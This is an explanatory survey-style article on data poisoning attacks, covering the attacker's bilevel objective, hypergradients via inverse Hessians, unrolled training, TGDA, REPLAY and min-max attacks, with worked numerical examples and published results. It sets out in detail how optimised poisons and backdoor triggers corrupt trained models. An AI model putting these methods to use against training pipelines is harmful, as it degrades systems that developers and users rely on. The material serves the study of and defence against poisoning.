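# The attacker's loss function and second-order optimisation in data poisoning

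## The poisoning problem and the derivatives it needs

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until a training loss (a score of how badly it fits the training examples) is low. Anyone who supplies some of the examples therefore has some influence over the parameters. Developers often gather data from sources they do not control, such as web pages and user feedback. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) mentions PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A malicious user could gradually degrade the service by sending it wrong feedback.

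In a very small example, the same researchers trained a logistic classifier to sort points on a plane into three classes. They then added a single point labelled "blue" and moved it step by step towards the place where the retrained classifier had the highest loss on separate, clean data. That one point changed the regions the classifier assigned to each class. In a second version, they moved the point so that the classifier labelled red points as blue while the other points kept their labels.

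### Types of attack

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning into three categories. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy. In the survey's illustration, poisons rotate the boundary of a street-sign classifier until it classifies stop signs as speed limits. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, or a small chosen set, and leaves the rest unaffected. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or sunglasses on a face, so that it assigns the attacker's chosen class to any input with the trigger. Backdoor attacks require access to the test input as well as the training data but, as *Witches' Brew* (2020) notes, the attacker does not have to know in advance which image it will want misclassified.

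Some attacks fall between these categories because they target a whole class rather than a single input or general accuracy. In an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a classifier read 8s as 3s, regardless of how it read the other digits. Poisoned examples making up less than 4% of the data raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to about 50%.

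Some backdoors need no optimisation, because the attacker only pastes a fixed patch onto some images and relabels them. According to Cinà and colleagues, this takes less computation than an optimised attack but may work less well and be easier to detect. The dispute about losses and derivatives therefore concerns indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and those backdoors whose poisons the attacker optimises.

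An attacker can add points to the training set or alter points already in it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider adding points the more realistic threat, because to alter existing data the attacker must have broken into the victim's database. Altering makes more sense when the "attacker" owns the data and wants to stop others from training on it, as in work on unlearnable examples. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) has an intermediate case, in which the attacker perturbs 9,000 of 45,000 MNIST training images with small noise.

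The difference is large in practice. Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise, which gives each image a faint pattern that predicts its label, so the model learns the pattern instead of the picture. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a common image network. With noise on every training image, test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 19.93%. With a fifth of the data clean, it was still 86.85%. When they added noisy images to the clean set as ordinary poisons, accuracy fell by only 0.19 percentage points. An attacker who can only add data cannot remove the clean examples. Even a poison budget of 100%, which is one poison for every clean point, leaves half the training set clean. Results from the two settings therefore don't measure the same thing.

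*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change an example's label, its input or both. Label flipping assigns wrong labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. Clean-label attacks keep the labels and change the inputs so slightly that a human checker would still agree with the label. Gradients are useful mainly for changing inputs, because a pixel can change by a small amount and a class label cannot.

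### The bilevel problem

Let $D_{tr}$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisons, $D_v$ a set of clean data held out from training, and $w$ the model's parameters. For an indiscriminate attack that adds points, Lu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, w),$$

where the number of poisons is a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the number of clean points. The right-hand side is the inner problem: the victim trains on clean and poisoned data together and ends at parameters $w_*$. The left-hand side is the outer problem: the attacker picks the poisons that make the loss of that trained model on clean data as high as possible. This outer quantity is the attacker's loss. A problem of this kind, whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation problem, is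 a bilevel problem. For a targeted attack the attacker replaces the held-out data with the chosen input, gives it the wrong label it wants, and minimises the loss instead. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, treats the bilevel problem as fundamental to poisoning in general and the other methods as heuristics for it.

The attacker wants the model to give wrong answers, but accuracy changes in jumps as examples cross a decision boundary, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker instead optimises a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy that classifiers train on. This is the mildest case of a surrogate loss, which replaces the true goal because it is differentiable or easier to compute. In the three-class example, Muñoz-González and colleagues compared the smooth loss with the actual error rate and found it a good approximation. Other surrogate losses differ much more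 from the original problem.

Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, the victim's architecture and the training procedure but has no test data, which is why the formula refers to held-out data. An attacker who knows less has to craft the poisons on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer to the victim's model.

### Why the obvious gradient is zero

Most attackers would like to solve the outer problem by gradient ascent. A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each quantity that can vary, and gradient ascent repeatedly moves all those quantities a little way uphill. Here the quantities are the pixel values of the poisons. However, $\mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*)$ evaluates the model on clean held-out data, which does not include the poisons, so they affect the attacker's loss only by changing $w_*$. If the attacker holds the parameters fixed, the gradient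 of the loss with respect to a poison's pixels is exactly zero.

For example, suppose a victim model estimates a single parameter $w$ by minimising half the sum of squared distances to its training data, which consist of nine clean numbers with mean 10 and one poison, $x$. The trained value is the average, $w_* = (90 + x)/10$. The attacker wants the estimate to be far from 10 and maximises $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$. That expression does not contain $x$, so its slope in $x$ is zero if $w$ is held fixed. But raising $x$ by 1 raises the trained value by 0.1. At $x = 20$, $w_* = 11$ and the true slope of the attacker's loss is $(11-10)\times 0.1 = 0.1$.

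The hypergradient is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the poisons, including the effect of retraining. By the chain rule, it is the product of two factors. The first is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the model's parameters, which any deep-learning library can compute. The second is the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the poisons, and nearly all the difficulty is in computing it.

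### Gradient, Hessian and inverse Hessian

The oldest way to get that second factor relies on a property of finished training. At a minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker nudges a poison, the minimum moves, and the gradient must be zero at the new place as well. Write $f$ for the training loss, $\ell$ for the attacker's loss and $x$ for the poisons. The requirement that $\nabla_w f$ stay at zero fixes how far $w_*$ moves, and the hypergradient becomes

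$$\frac{d\ell}{dx} = -\,\nabla_{xw} f\,\left(\nabla_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\nabla_w \ell .$$

This is implicit differentiation, which Biggio and colleagues applied in 2012 to poisoning support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. The matrix $\nabla_{ww} f$ is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. It measures curvature, or how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. The higher the curvature, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. The mixed derivative $\nabla_{xw} f$ measures how the training gradient changes when a poison changes. In the one-parameter example, the Hessian is 10 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives $1/10$ for the movement of $w_*$, as before.

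When a model has more than one parameter, the Hessian can change the direction of the attacker's gradient as well as its size. If the curvature is 100 along one direction in parameter space and 1 along another, and the attacker's loss rises equally fast along both, multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first component of the gradient by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. A small change to the poisons can move the trained model much further along the flat, low-curvature direction than along the steep one, so the useful poisons are those that push along the flat direction. An attacker who ignores the Hessian treats both directions as equally promising. This is the basic argument for using curvature information, but how much it matters in a real network is an empirical question.

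The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues put the time to compute and invert it on the order of $p^3$. A network with a million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Attackers instead use Hessian–vector products. The product of the Hessian with a vector $z$ is the change in the gradient when the parameters move slightly in the direction $z$, divided by the size of the move. Two gradient computations give a good approximation, and automatic differentiation gives the exact product with a similar amount of computation. To apply the inverse Hessian to a vector $g$, the attacker solves $(\nabla_{ww} f)\,v = g$ for $v$. Conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method, does this with repeated Hessian–vector products, without forming or inverting the Hessian.

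Even with this saving, implicit differentiation still assumes that training has reached a minimum. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues warned that the hypergradient is imprecise when training has only loosely converged, and concluded that implicit differentiation was not usable in practice against neural networks. Five years later, Lu and colleagues used it to attack neural networks.

### What "second-order" means

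In ordinary optimisation, a second-order method uses curvature to choose its step. Newton's method, the standard example, multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian before taking each step. Papers on poisoning use the term much more loosely, applying it or a similar term to at least five different things.

(a) *An inverse Hessian can appear inside the hypergradient*, as it does in Biggio and colleagues' attack and in total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attack of Lu and colleagues. The Hessian is that of the victim's training loss, and the attacker needs its inverse to compute the direction of ascent. The attacker then takes a plain gradient step. By the usual definition this is a first-order method for the outer problem, even though the gradient contains second derivatives.

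(b) *Unrolling.* The attacker runs some number of the victim's training steps and differentiates through them from the last back to the first, without assuming that training has reached a minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps. Each backward step requires a Hessian–vector product but no matrix inversion. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.05, the computed effect of the poison on $w$ after one training step is 0.05, which depends only on the mixed derivative. The Hessian enters with the second step, and the effect is 0.075 after two steps and 0.0875 after three, approaching the exact 0.1 as steps are added. Lu and colleagues make the same connection when they describe TGDA as the limit of unrolling over infinitely many steps.

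(c) *Newton-type steps.* These come closest to the textbook meaning of second-order optimisation. Lu and colleagues list two Newton-type solvers as alternatives to TGDA. In gradient descent Newton, the simulated victim takes Newton steps instead of gradient steps. In follow-the-ridge, it takes a gradient step with a correction that contains the inverse Hessian. Both methods apply these steps only to the victim's parameters and still update the poisons using the hypergradient. In preliminary experiments, Lu and colleagues found TGDA the most effective of the three.

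(d) *Mixed derivatives only.* Gradient matching, the method used in *Witches' Brew*, crafts poisons whose training gradients move the parameters in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker's loss depends on these gradients, so improving a poison requires differentiating a gradient with respect to pixels. The result is a mixed second derivative, taken once in the parameters and once in the data, and it doesn't involve the Hessian. Attacks that choose a bad parameter vector beforehand and look for poisons that make training settle there have the same structure. People often call these methods first-order, which is accurate only if the term means "without the Hessian", since they do use second derivatives.

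(e) *Curvature in the attacker's loss itself.* A deep network has many minima, so a victim who retrains from a different random start may end up far from the model on which the attacker crafted the poisons. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore optimises the poisons against the worst model within a short distance $\rho$ of the trained one, which it estimates with a single gradient step. Sharpness, the amount by which a loss can rise over such a distance, depends on curvature, in this case the curvature of the attacker's loss rather than the training loss. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea to recommender systems. Its plots of the attacker's loss around the trained parameters are markedly smoother than those of the attack it modifies, which is consistent with the aim of making poisons that survive a change of model.

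Few attacks avoid second derivatives altogether. Label flipping avoids them because it changes no pixels, and a backdoor with a fixed trigger avoids them too. An attack on a frozen model needs only first derivatives if it raises the loss of the altered images at fixed parameters. Gradient matching usually fixes the parameters too, but it needs second derivatives because it differentiates a gradient. Error-minimising noise uses only first derivatives, alternating between updates to the model and updates to the noise.

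Min-max attacks use a zero-sum formulation, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the victim minimises. The poisons then appear directly in the attacker's loss, so its direct gradient with respect to them is no longer zero. At the victim's minimum, the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters is zero, so the hypergradient term containing the inverse Hessian is also zero. The attacker therefore avoids the curvature problem by changing its goal. Lu and colleagues object that the new goal need not reflect the effect on test data, since an attacker can raise the total loss with poisons that the model fails to fit while still classifying clean data correctly.

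For these reasons, many comparisons between "first-order" and "second-order" attacks are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues credit their results to a suitable loss together with second-order information. When TGDA beats a min-max attack, both the loss and the derivatives differ, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Two of their other baselines, the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues and MetaPoison, work by unrolling and already contain Hessian–vector products. Comparing TGDA with these baselines therefore compares different ways of using curvature. TGDA also differs from the back-gradient attack in other ways, such as producing its poisons in batches with a separate network.

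### Three views of what makes poisons strong

One view is that an attack's strength depends on its hypergradient. The attacker should optimise the loss it cares about and differentiate through the victim's training as accurately as it can, either by implicit differentiation, as in TGDA, or by exact unrolling. On this view, results against neural networks are weak because the attacks solve the bilevel problem poorly, and better derivatives will produce stronger poisons.

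The opposing view is that solving the full problem is not worth the computation. On this view, a well-chosen surrogate loss with gradients that are easy to compute, as in gradient matching or min-max attacks, gives the attacker most of what they need, and the computation saved can go into more poisons or into larger or more robust models.

A more sceptical view is that both choices matter less than the circumstances of the attack: the victim's architecture, the amount of clean data, the poison budget, and whether the attacker can alter data or only add to it. Lu and colleagues themselves report that earlier attacks weaken as the training set grows, even when poisons remain 3% of it, and that convolutional networks resist poisoning better than simpler models.

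These views differ on three questions. The first is whether changing the attacker's loss changes the damage when the solver stays the same. The second is whether curvature information makes poisons stronger when the loss stays the same. The third is whether attackers can compute curvature well enough in deep networks and language models for the answer to matter there.

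## The case for differentiating through the victim's training

Supporters of exact hypergradients argue that poisons cause harm only through retraining, so an attacker who leaves retraining out of the calculation is optimising something other than the damage. They say the attacker should instead follow the hypergradient to increase the damage.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument in a general form. It treats the choices made before training, from the data to the learning rate, as the input to a single function that trains a model and returns a measure of its performance. Choosing poisons then becomes an optimisation problem with a very large number of variables, and gradients often work better on such problems than trying options one by one.

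### One poison against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacks a model for which the derivative has an exact formula. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the points on either side. The band around the boundary is called the margin. Training points outside the margin on the correct side have no effect on the boundary. Points exactly on the edge of the margin help determine the boundary's position, and points inside the margin or on the wrong side affect it with a fixed maximum weight.

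When the poison moves a little, the points on the edge must stay there for the SVM to remain optimal, so their weights and the position of the boundary have to shift to compensate. Writing this requirement for each of these points gives a set of linear equations, and the solution is the rate at which the boundary moves. The attacker has to invert a matrix with one row for each point on the edge plus one more, so the matrix stays small with 100 training images.

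The attack starts from a copy of a training point with its label flipped. The attacker retrains the SVM, computes the gradient of the loss on held-out data, moves the poison point a small fixed distance in that direction, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the gradient formula holds only while each training point keeps its place on, inside or outside the margin. If the poison point moves where it no longer affects the decision boundary, the attack stalls.

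Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images and 500 held-out ones. In the runs they display, moving a single mislabelled copy of an image along the gradient raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The starting error already includes the effect of adding the copy, so the increase came entirely from moving it. The change was also recognisable in the images, as the bottom of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1. These are selected runs on a tiny training set, where one image is 1% of the data, and the results varied a lot across repeats with new samples. Still, they show how much using the derivative can add to a plain label flip.

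### Deriving the hypergradient

The same reasoning works for any model with a smooth training loss. As before, $f$ is the training loss, $\ell$ the attacker's loss, $x$ the poisons and $w_*$ the trained parameters. The chain rule splits the effect of the poisons on the attacker's loss into two parts:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dx} = \nabla_x \ell + \left(\frac{dw_*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w \ell .$$

The first part is the direct term, the change in the attacker's loss when the parameters stay fixed. It is zero for a neural network and a loss on held-out data. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that it can be non-zero for some other models. For instance, an SVM with a curved boundary classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training points, which may include the poison.

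The second part needs $dw_*/dx$, which follows from the condition that the training gradient stays at zero as the poisons change: $\nabla_w f(x, w_*(x)) = 0$ for every $x$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_{xw} f + \left(\frac{dw_*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{ww} f = 0 .$$

The first term is the change in the training gradient that the poison causes directly. The second is the change that comes from the movement of the parameters, and the two must cancel. If the Hessian $\nabla_{ww} f$ has an inverse, the attacker can solve for $dw_*/dx$ and substitute the result into the chain rule:

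$$\frac{d\ell}{dx} = \nabla_x \ell - \nabla_{xw} f\,\left(\nabla_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\nabla_w \ell .$$

This is the earlier formula with the direct term added. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient.

The derivation assumes that the losses are smooth, that training reaches a point of zero gradient, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that a slightly different poison leads training to a slightly different version of the same minimum. A strictly convex training loss meets the last assumption automatically because it has a single minimum. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, all earlier gradient-based poisoning attacks targeted learners with convex losses.

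### Computing the inverse-Hessian product

The order of multiplication determines how much computation the attacker needs. An attacker who first computed $dw_*/dx$ would have to solve a separate system of equations for every pixel, or 784 systems for one MNIST digit. An attacker who multiplies from the right solves only the system $(\nabla_{ww} f)\,v = \nabla_w \ell$ and then multiplies $v$ by the mixed derivative. Since $v$ is the same for every poison, the attacker can reuse it for all the pixels of all the poisons.

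Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this calculation to modern machine learning for a different purpose, which was to explain a prediction by finding the training examples responsible for it. An influence function, an older tool from statistics, estimates how a fitted model would change after a very small change to one data point. Removing a point $z$ from $N$ training points changes the parameters by an estimated $\tfrac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla_w \ell(z)$, where $H$ is the average Hessian and $\ell(z)$ is the training loss on that point. An attacker can use the same tool by moving the point instead of removing it, which turns the gradient in this formula into a mixed derivative. Lu and colleagues group the influence attack with that of Biggio and colleagues because both contain the inverse Hessian.

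The approximation works better for moving a point than for removing one. In the earlier example of nine clean numbers with mean 10 and a poison at 20, the trained average is 11. Removing the poison changes the average by −1, but the influence formula gives −0.9, because it extrapolates from an infinitesimal change to a complete removal. An attacker moving a point can avoid extrapolating so far by taking a small step, retraining, and computing a new derivative.

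To solve for $v$ in a large model, Koh and Liang proposed conjugate gradient. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) explains the idea by turning the equation into a minimisation. With $H$ for the Hessian and $g$ for $\nabla_w \ell$, the vector $v$ is the lowest point of

$$q(v) = \tfrac12\, v^{\top} H v - g^{\top} v ,$$

because the slope of $q$ is $Hv - g$, which is zero exactly when $Hv = g$. When all curvatures are positive, $q$ is a bowl with one lowest point. Conjugate gradient starts at $v = 0$, where the steepest way down is along $g$, and moves to the lowest point on that line. It then picks a new direction that will not undo the progress along the old one, moves to the lowest point on the new line, and so on. An iteration takes one Hessian–vector product and a few dot products.

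This is guaranteed to be exact only after as many iterations as the model has parameters, but Koh and Liang stopped much earlier and found the approximation close enough, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) notes. They could also estimate the Hessian from a small batch of the training data. They also proposed LiSSA, a randomised method that *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) describes. Each iteration of LiSSA takes one Hessian–vector product, which can be computed from as little as a single training example.

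The last step, multiplying the mixed derivative by $v$, takes little computation. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the same two-gradient approximation as for Hessian–vector products, but take the gradients with respect to the poison's pixels. Only the poisons' contribution to the training loss depends on those pixels, so this step does not involve the clean data. Nearly all the computation goes into finding $v$ and training the model accurately enough for the formula to apply.

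### Unrolling a short training run

The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues avoids the need for accurate training by unrolling. The victim's simulated training becomes a fixed number $K$ of gradient steps with step size $\eta$,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w f(x, w_t) ,$$

and the attacker differentiates through that computation as it stands.

The backward pass carries a vector $u$, which starts as the gradient of the attacker's loss at the final parameters. At each training step, going from last to first, the attacker computes the poison's effect through that step, $-\eta\,\nabla_{xw} f\,u$, and adds it to a running total. They then replace $u$ with $u - \eta\,\nabla_{ww} f\,u$ to account for later training partly correcting earlier changes. When the pass reaches the start of training, the running total is the hypergradient for $K$ steps.

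The backward pass through training needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large model. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore run training in reverse, recovering $w_{t-1}$ from $w_t$ by adding back the gradient step. They consider this possible for gradient descent with a fixed step size, but their algorithm adds back the gradient at the later parameters because the earlier ones are still unknown. On the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ with a step size of 0.5, training moves $w$ from 1 to 0.5, and the reversed step returns it to 0.75. With a step size of 0.01, the reversed step returns it to 0.9999, so the error matters less when steps are small. Engstrom and colleagues say that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible, and that reversing training causes numerical precision problems.

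Even so, the attack worked on small problems. With 100 training examples from Spambase, a collection of emails, poisons making up 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%. With 1,000 training images from MNIST, poisons making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error rate of a logistic classifier, a far larger increase than random label flips caused. Muñoz-González and colleagues also crafted poisons by differentiating through every layer of a convolutional network, which they present as a proof of concept. Earlier work had attacked such networks only by treating their final features as the input to a simpler classifier.

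The attack was still slow because the attacker optimised one poison at a time, holding the others fixed, and simulated a training run for every update.

### TGDA: one network makes all the poisons

Lu and colleagues returned to implicit differentiation with an attack called TGDA. The attacker trains a second neural network, a generator, instead of adjusting the pixels of each poison separately. The generator takes a clean image and its label and produces an altered image with the same label. The chain rule converts the hypergradient with respect to the poisons into a gradient for the generator's parameters.

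Before the attack, the victim's model trains on clean data until it converges. The generator first learns to reproduce its input, so that the altered images will start close to real ones. The attacker then alternates between the two networks. A round of the attack has these steps:

1. The generator turns a batch of clean images into poisons.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss on held-out data with respect to the victim's parameters.
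3. Conjugate gradient finds the product of that gradient with the inverse Hessian of the training loss.
4. The attacker multiplies the result by the mixed derivative, passes it back through the generator, and moves the generator's parameters uphill.
5. The simulated victim takes 20 ordinary gradient steps on the clean and poisoned data together.

After 200 epochs, the generator produces the final poisons, and a new model trains on them using the same procedure as the original clean model. This step is important for a fair test because the attacker's simulated victim has trained on a long sequence of changing poisons, while a real victim trains on only the final set.

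The generator is the main reason TGDA can handle many poisons. Its number of parameters doesn't depend on how many images it alters, so according to Lu and colleagues the running time doesn't grow with the poison budget. Because the same network makes every poison, the attack can also coordinate them. However, the attacker is limited to poisons the generator can produce. Lu and colleagues suggest that this limit may explain why their poisons against neural networks looked so much like clean images, while those against logistic regression were visibly different. For ResNet-18 they also had to split the data into eight parts and run the attack separately on each, which restricts coordination among the poisons.

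TGDA may also violate its own formula's assumption that the simulated victim is at a minimum, because the victim takes only 20 steps between generator updates. The attack keeps the victim's parameters from round to round, so the victim follows a slowly moving minimum instead of starting again each time. How close it stays depends on how fast the generator changes. Lu and colleagues chose 20 steps because real victims usually train to convergence, and they criticise earlier attacks for simulating only one. With a 3% poison budget, TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 percentage points.

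### An example with one steep and one flat direction

A model with two parameters is enough to compare unrolling with the inverse Hessian. Suppose the training loss is

$$f = \tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac12 (0.01)\, w_2^2 - x_1 w_1 - x_2 w_2 .$$

The curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 0.01 along the second. The poison has two adjustable quantities: $x_1$ pushes the first parameter, and $x_2$ pushes the second with the same strength. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters is $(1,\ 0.1)$, so a small change in the first parameter affects that loss ten times as much as an equal change in the second. An attacker who ignored curvature would change the poison in the direction $(1,\ 0.1)$.

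Now let the victim take $K$ gradient steps with a step size of 0.5. The first step passes on half of any change in the poison. Every later step keeps a fraction $1 - 0.5h$ of the accumulated effect, where $h$ is the curvature, and adds another half. Summing these contributions gives the total effect of the poison on a parameter with curvature $h$:

$$\frac{1-(1-0.5h)^K}{h} .$$

The hypergradient multiplies each component of the attacker's gradient by this weight.

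| Training steps | Weight, curvature 1 | Weight, curvature 0.01 | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | (0.75, 0.10) |
| 21 | 1.00 | 9.99 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 200 | 1.00 | 63.3 | (1.00, 6.33) |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100 | (1.00, 10.0) |

After two training steps, the second parameter hardly matters to the attack. After 21 steps the two parameters matter equally, and as the number of steps grows further, the second approaches ten times the importance of the first. The first parameter lies in the steep direction and gets within 1% of its final weight in seven steps, while the second lies in the flat direction and takes about 920.

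The last row is the result TGDA is meant to produce. As $K$ grows, the power term in the formula shrinks to zero and the weight approaches $1/h$, the same weight that multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives. This is why Lu and colleagues can describe TGDA as unrolling with infinitely many steps. The limit exists only if each curvature is positive and the step size is small enough for training to converge. LiSSA sums the same series using random samples of the Hessian, so stopping it early resembles unrolling fewer steps.

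If both curvatures were equal, the weights would be equal too, for any $K$. The hypergradient would then always point along $(1,\ 0.1)$ and only its length would change, which the attacker could correct by changing the step size. Curvature changes the direction of the attack only when the Hessian is ill-conditioned, meaning its largest curvature is many times its smallest (100 times in this example).

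How much the attacker gains from using the Hessian depends on when the victim stops training. Suppose the attacker can move the poison only a fixed small distance. If the victim trains to convergence, the true hypergradient is $(1,\ 10)$, and moving along $(1,\ 0.1)$, which ignores curvature, raises the attacker's loss by only 20% as much as moving along the hypergradient. This is a strong case for using the Hessian. But if the victim stops after 21 steps, the true hypergradient is $(1,\ 1)$, and ignoring curvature achieves 77% of the possible increase. Using the full inverse Hessian also achieves 77%, because it assumes convergence and so puts too much weight on a flat direction in which the victim has barely begun to move.

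When attackers cut conjugate gradient short for convenience, the effect is similar to stopping early. In this example, the first iteration gives about $(1.01,\ 0.10)$, which is the attacker's gradient scaled up slightly. The second gives the exact answer, $(1,\ 10)$. A real network has far more than two distinct curvatures and needs many more iterations, and a solver that stops too soon will tend to neglect the flattest directions.

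The other approximation is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature to keep the equations stable. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* includes this term in its inverse-Hessian product. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the hypergradient in the example becomes $(0.91,\ 0.91)$, which has the same direction as for a victim that stops after 21 steps. The choice of $\lambda$ is therefore also an implicit assumption about how long the victim trains.

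An attack that unrolls very few steps can use very little curvature information even if it is formally second-order. When Lu and colleagues ran MetaPoison as a baseline, they used two unrolled steps and an ensemble of 24 models. Two steps are enough for a Hessian–vector product to appear in the calculation, but in the example above, the two-step direction is within two degrees of the direction that ignores curvature. The amount of curvature information depends on the product of the step size, the curvature and the number of steps.

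### REPLAY: differentiating through the whole run

The obvious way to handle a victim that stops early is to unroll exactly as many steps as the victim takes. Engstrom and colleagues do this with an algorithm named REPLAY, which computes hypergradients, which they call metagradients. They report exact results for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

Memory was the main obstacle. Software for automatic differentiation normally stores the intermediate result of every operation, which would take terabytes for a complete training run even on MNIST. A method that needs less memory trains the model once and, after each step, saves its state, meaning the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. The attacker then works backwards one step at a time, as in the back-gradient attack. This still requires one saved state per training step. For a model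 with a billion parameters trained with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages per parameter, each state takes about 12 gigabytes at standard precision, so 1,024 steps would take about 12 terabytes.

REPLAY saves only some of the states and recomputes the others when it needs them. This works if training is deterministic, with the data order and every other random choice fixed in advance, because repeating the steps from a saved state then reproduces the later states exactly. The algorithm divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then replays the last segment, saving the state at the start of each of $k$ smaller segments inside it. It continues dividing until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory, differentiates backwards through them, deletes them, and moves to the preceding segment.

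For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm stores at most about $k\log_k T$ states and performs the equivalent of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. With 1,024 steps, $k = 2$ requires 20 states and 11 runs, while $k = 32$ requires 64 states and 3 runs, so the attacker can use more memory to reduce computing time. In the billion-parameter example, 64 states take about 770 gigabytes.

These counts leave out the backward pass itself, which takes a lot of computation. Training already computes gradients with a backward pass, so differentiating through training requires a backward pass through that backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Their implementation also needs higher numerical precision than much of modern training uses, and cannot use the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

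An attacker who differentiates through the victim's training does not need an inverse Hessian, and the training does not have to reach a minimum. The derivative accounts for when the victim stops and which optimiser it uses. It can also include the learning rate, which implicit differentiation cannot handle because the learning rate does not appear in the training loss. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that implicit differentiation is not guaranteed to be correct when the loss is not convex.

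Their poisoning attack applies REPLAY directly to the bilevel problem, altering 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In each round, the attacker trains a new model from a new random start on reshuffled data and uses REPLAY to compute the hypergradient of the model's loss on a batch of held-out images. The attacker then moves every pixel in the altered images up or down by the same fixed amount, according to the sign of its hypergradient. The attacker can also change the labels by spreading probability over several classes, so unlike TGDA, this is not a clean-label attack. The poisons lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%, though the victim used a training procedure that the researchers had modified to make the hypergradients usable.

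Curvature can reverse the sign of a pixel's gradient even when it leaves the sign of every parameter's direction unchanged. In the two-parameter example, the directions $(1,\ 0.1)$ and $(1,\ 10)$ have the same signs, so an attacker who used only signs would take the same step in both cases if each pixel affected only one parameter. In a real network, one pixel affects many parameters at once. Take a pixel that pushes the first parameter up and the second down with equal strength. Without curvature its gradient is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so the attacker makes it brighter, but for a victim that trains to convergence the hypergradient is $1 - 10 = -9$, so the attacker should make it darker.

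Even an exact hypergradient is exact only for the training run that the attacker simulates. A real victim will start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. If the attacker starts from new random parameters in every round, they update the poisons using derivatives from many simulated runs, so the poisons are less likely to depend on the details of one. However, each update then requires the equivalent of several complete training runs, and the updates must run one after another.

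## The case for cheaper objectives and first-order gradients

Supporters of less compute-intensive attacks think the attacker can usually avoid this computation by choosing a different loss, which may need no inverse Hessian, or even no retraining. The attacker can then use the saved computation to attack larger models or make more attempts.

### When attacker and victim share a loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang introduced a zero-sum attack in 2017, in which the attacker maximises the victim's own training loss $f$:

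$$\max_x\ \min_w\ f(x, w) .$$

Putting $f$ in place of the attacker's loss in the hypergradient formula gives

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \nabla_x f - \nabla_{xw} f\,\left(\nabla_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\nabla_w f = \nabla_x f .$$

The curvature term drops out because $\nabla_w f$ is zero at the trained parameters. Moving a poison still changes those parameters, but near a minimum a small change in them leaves the loss almost unchanged. This result is called the envelope theorem. The remaining term is the gradient of the poisons' own training loss at fixed parameters, which takes one ordinary backward pass. The attacker can therefore alternate between training the model on the current data and moving the poisons to raise their loss under that model.

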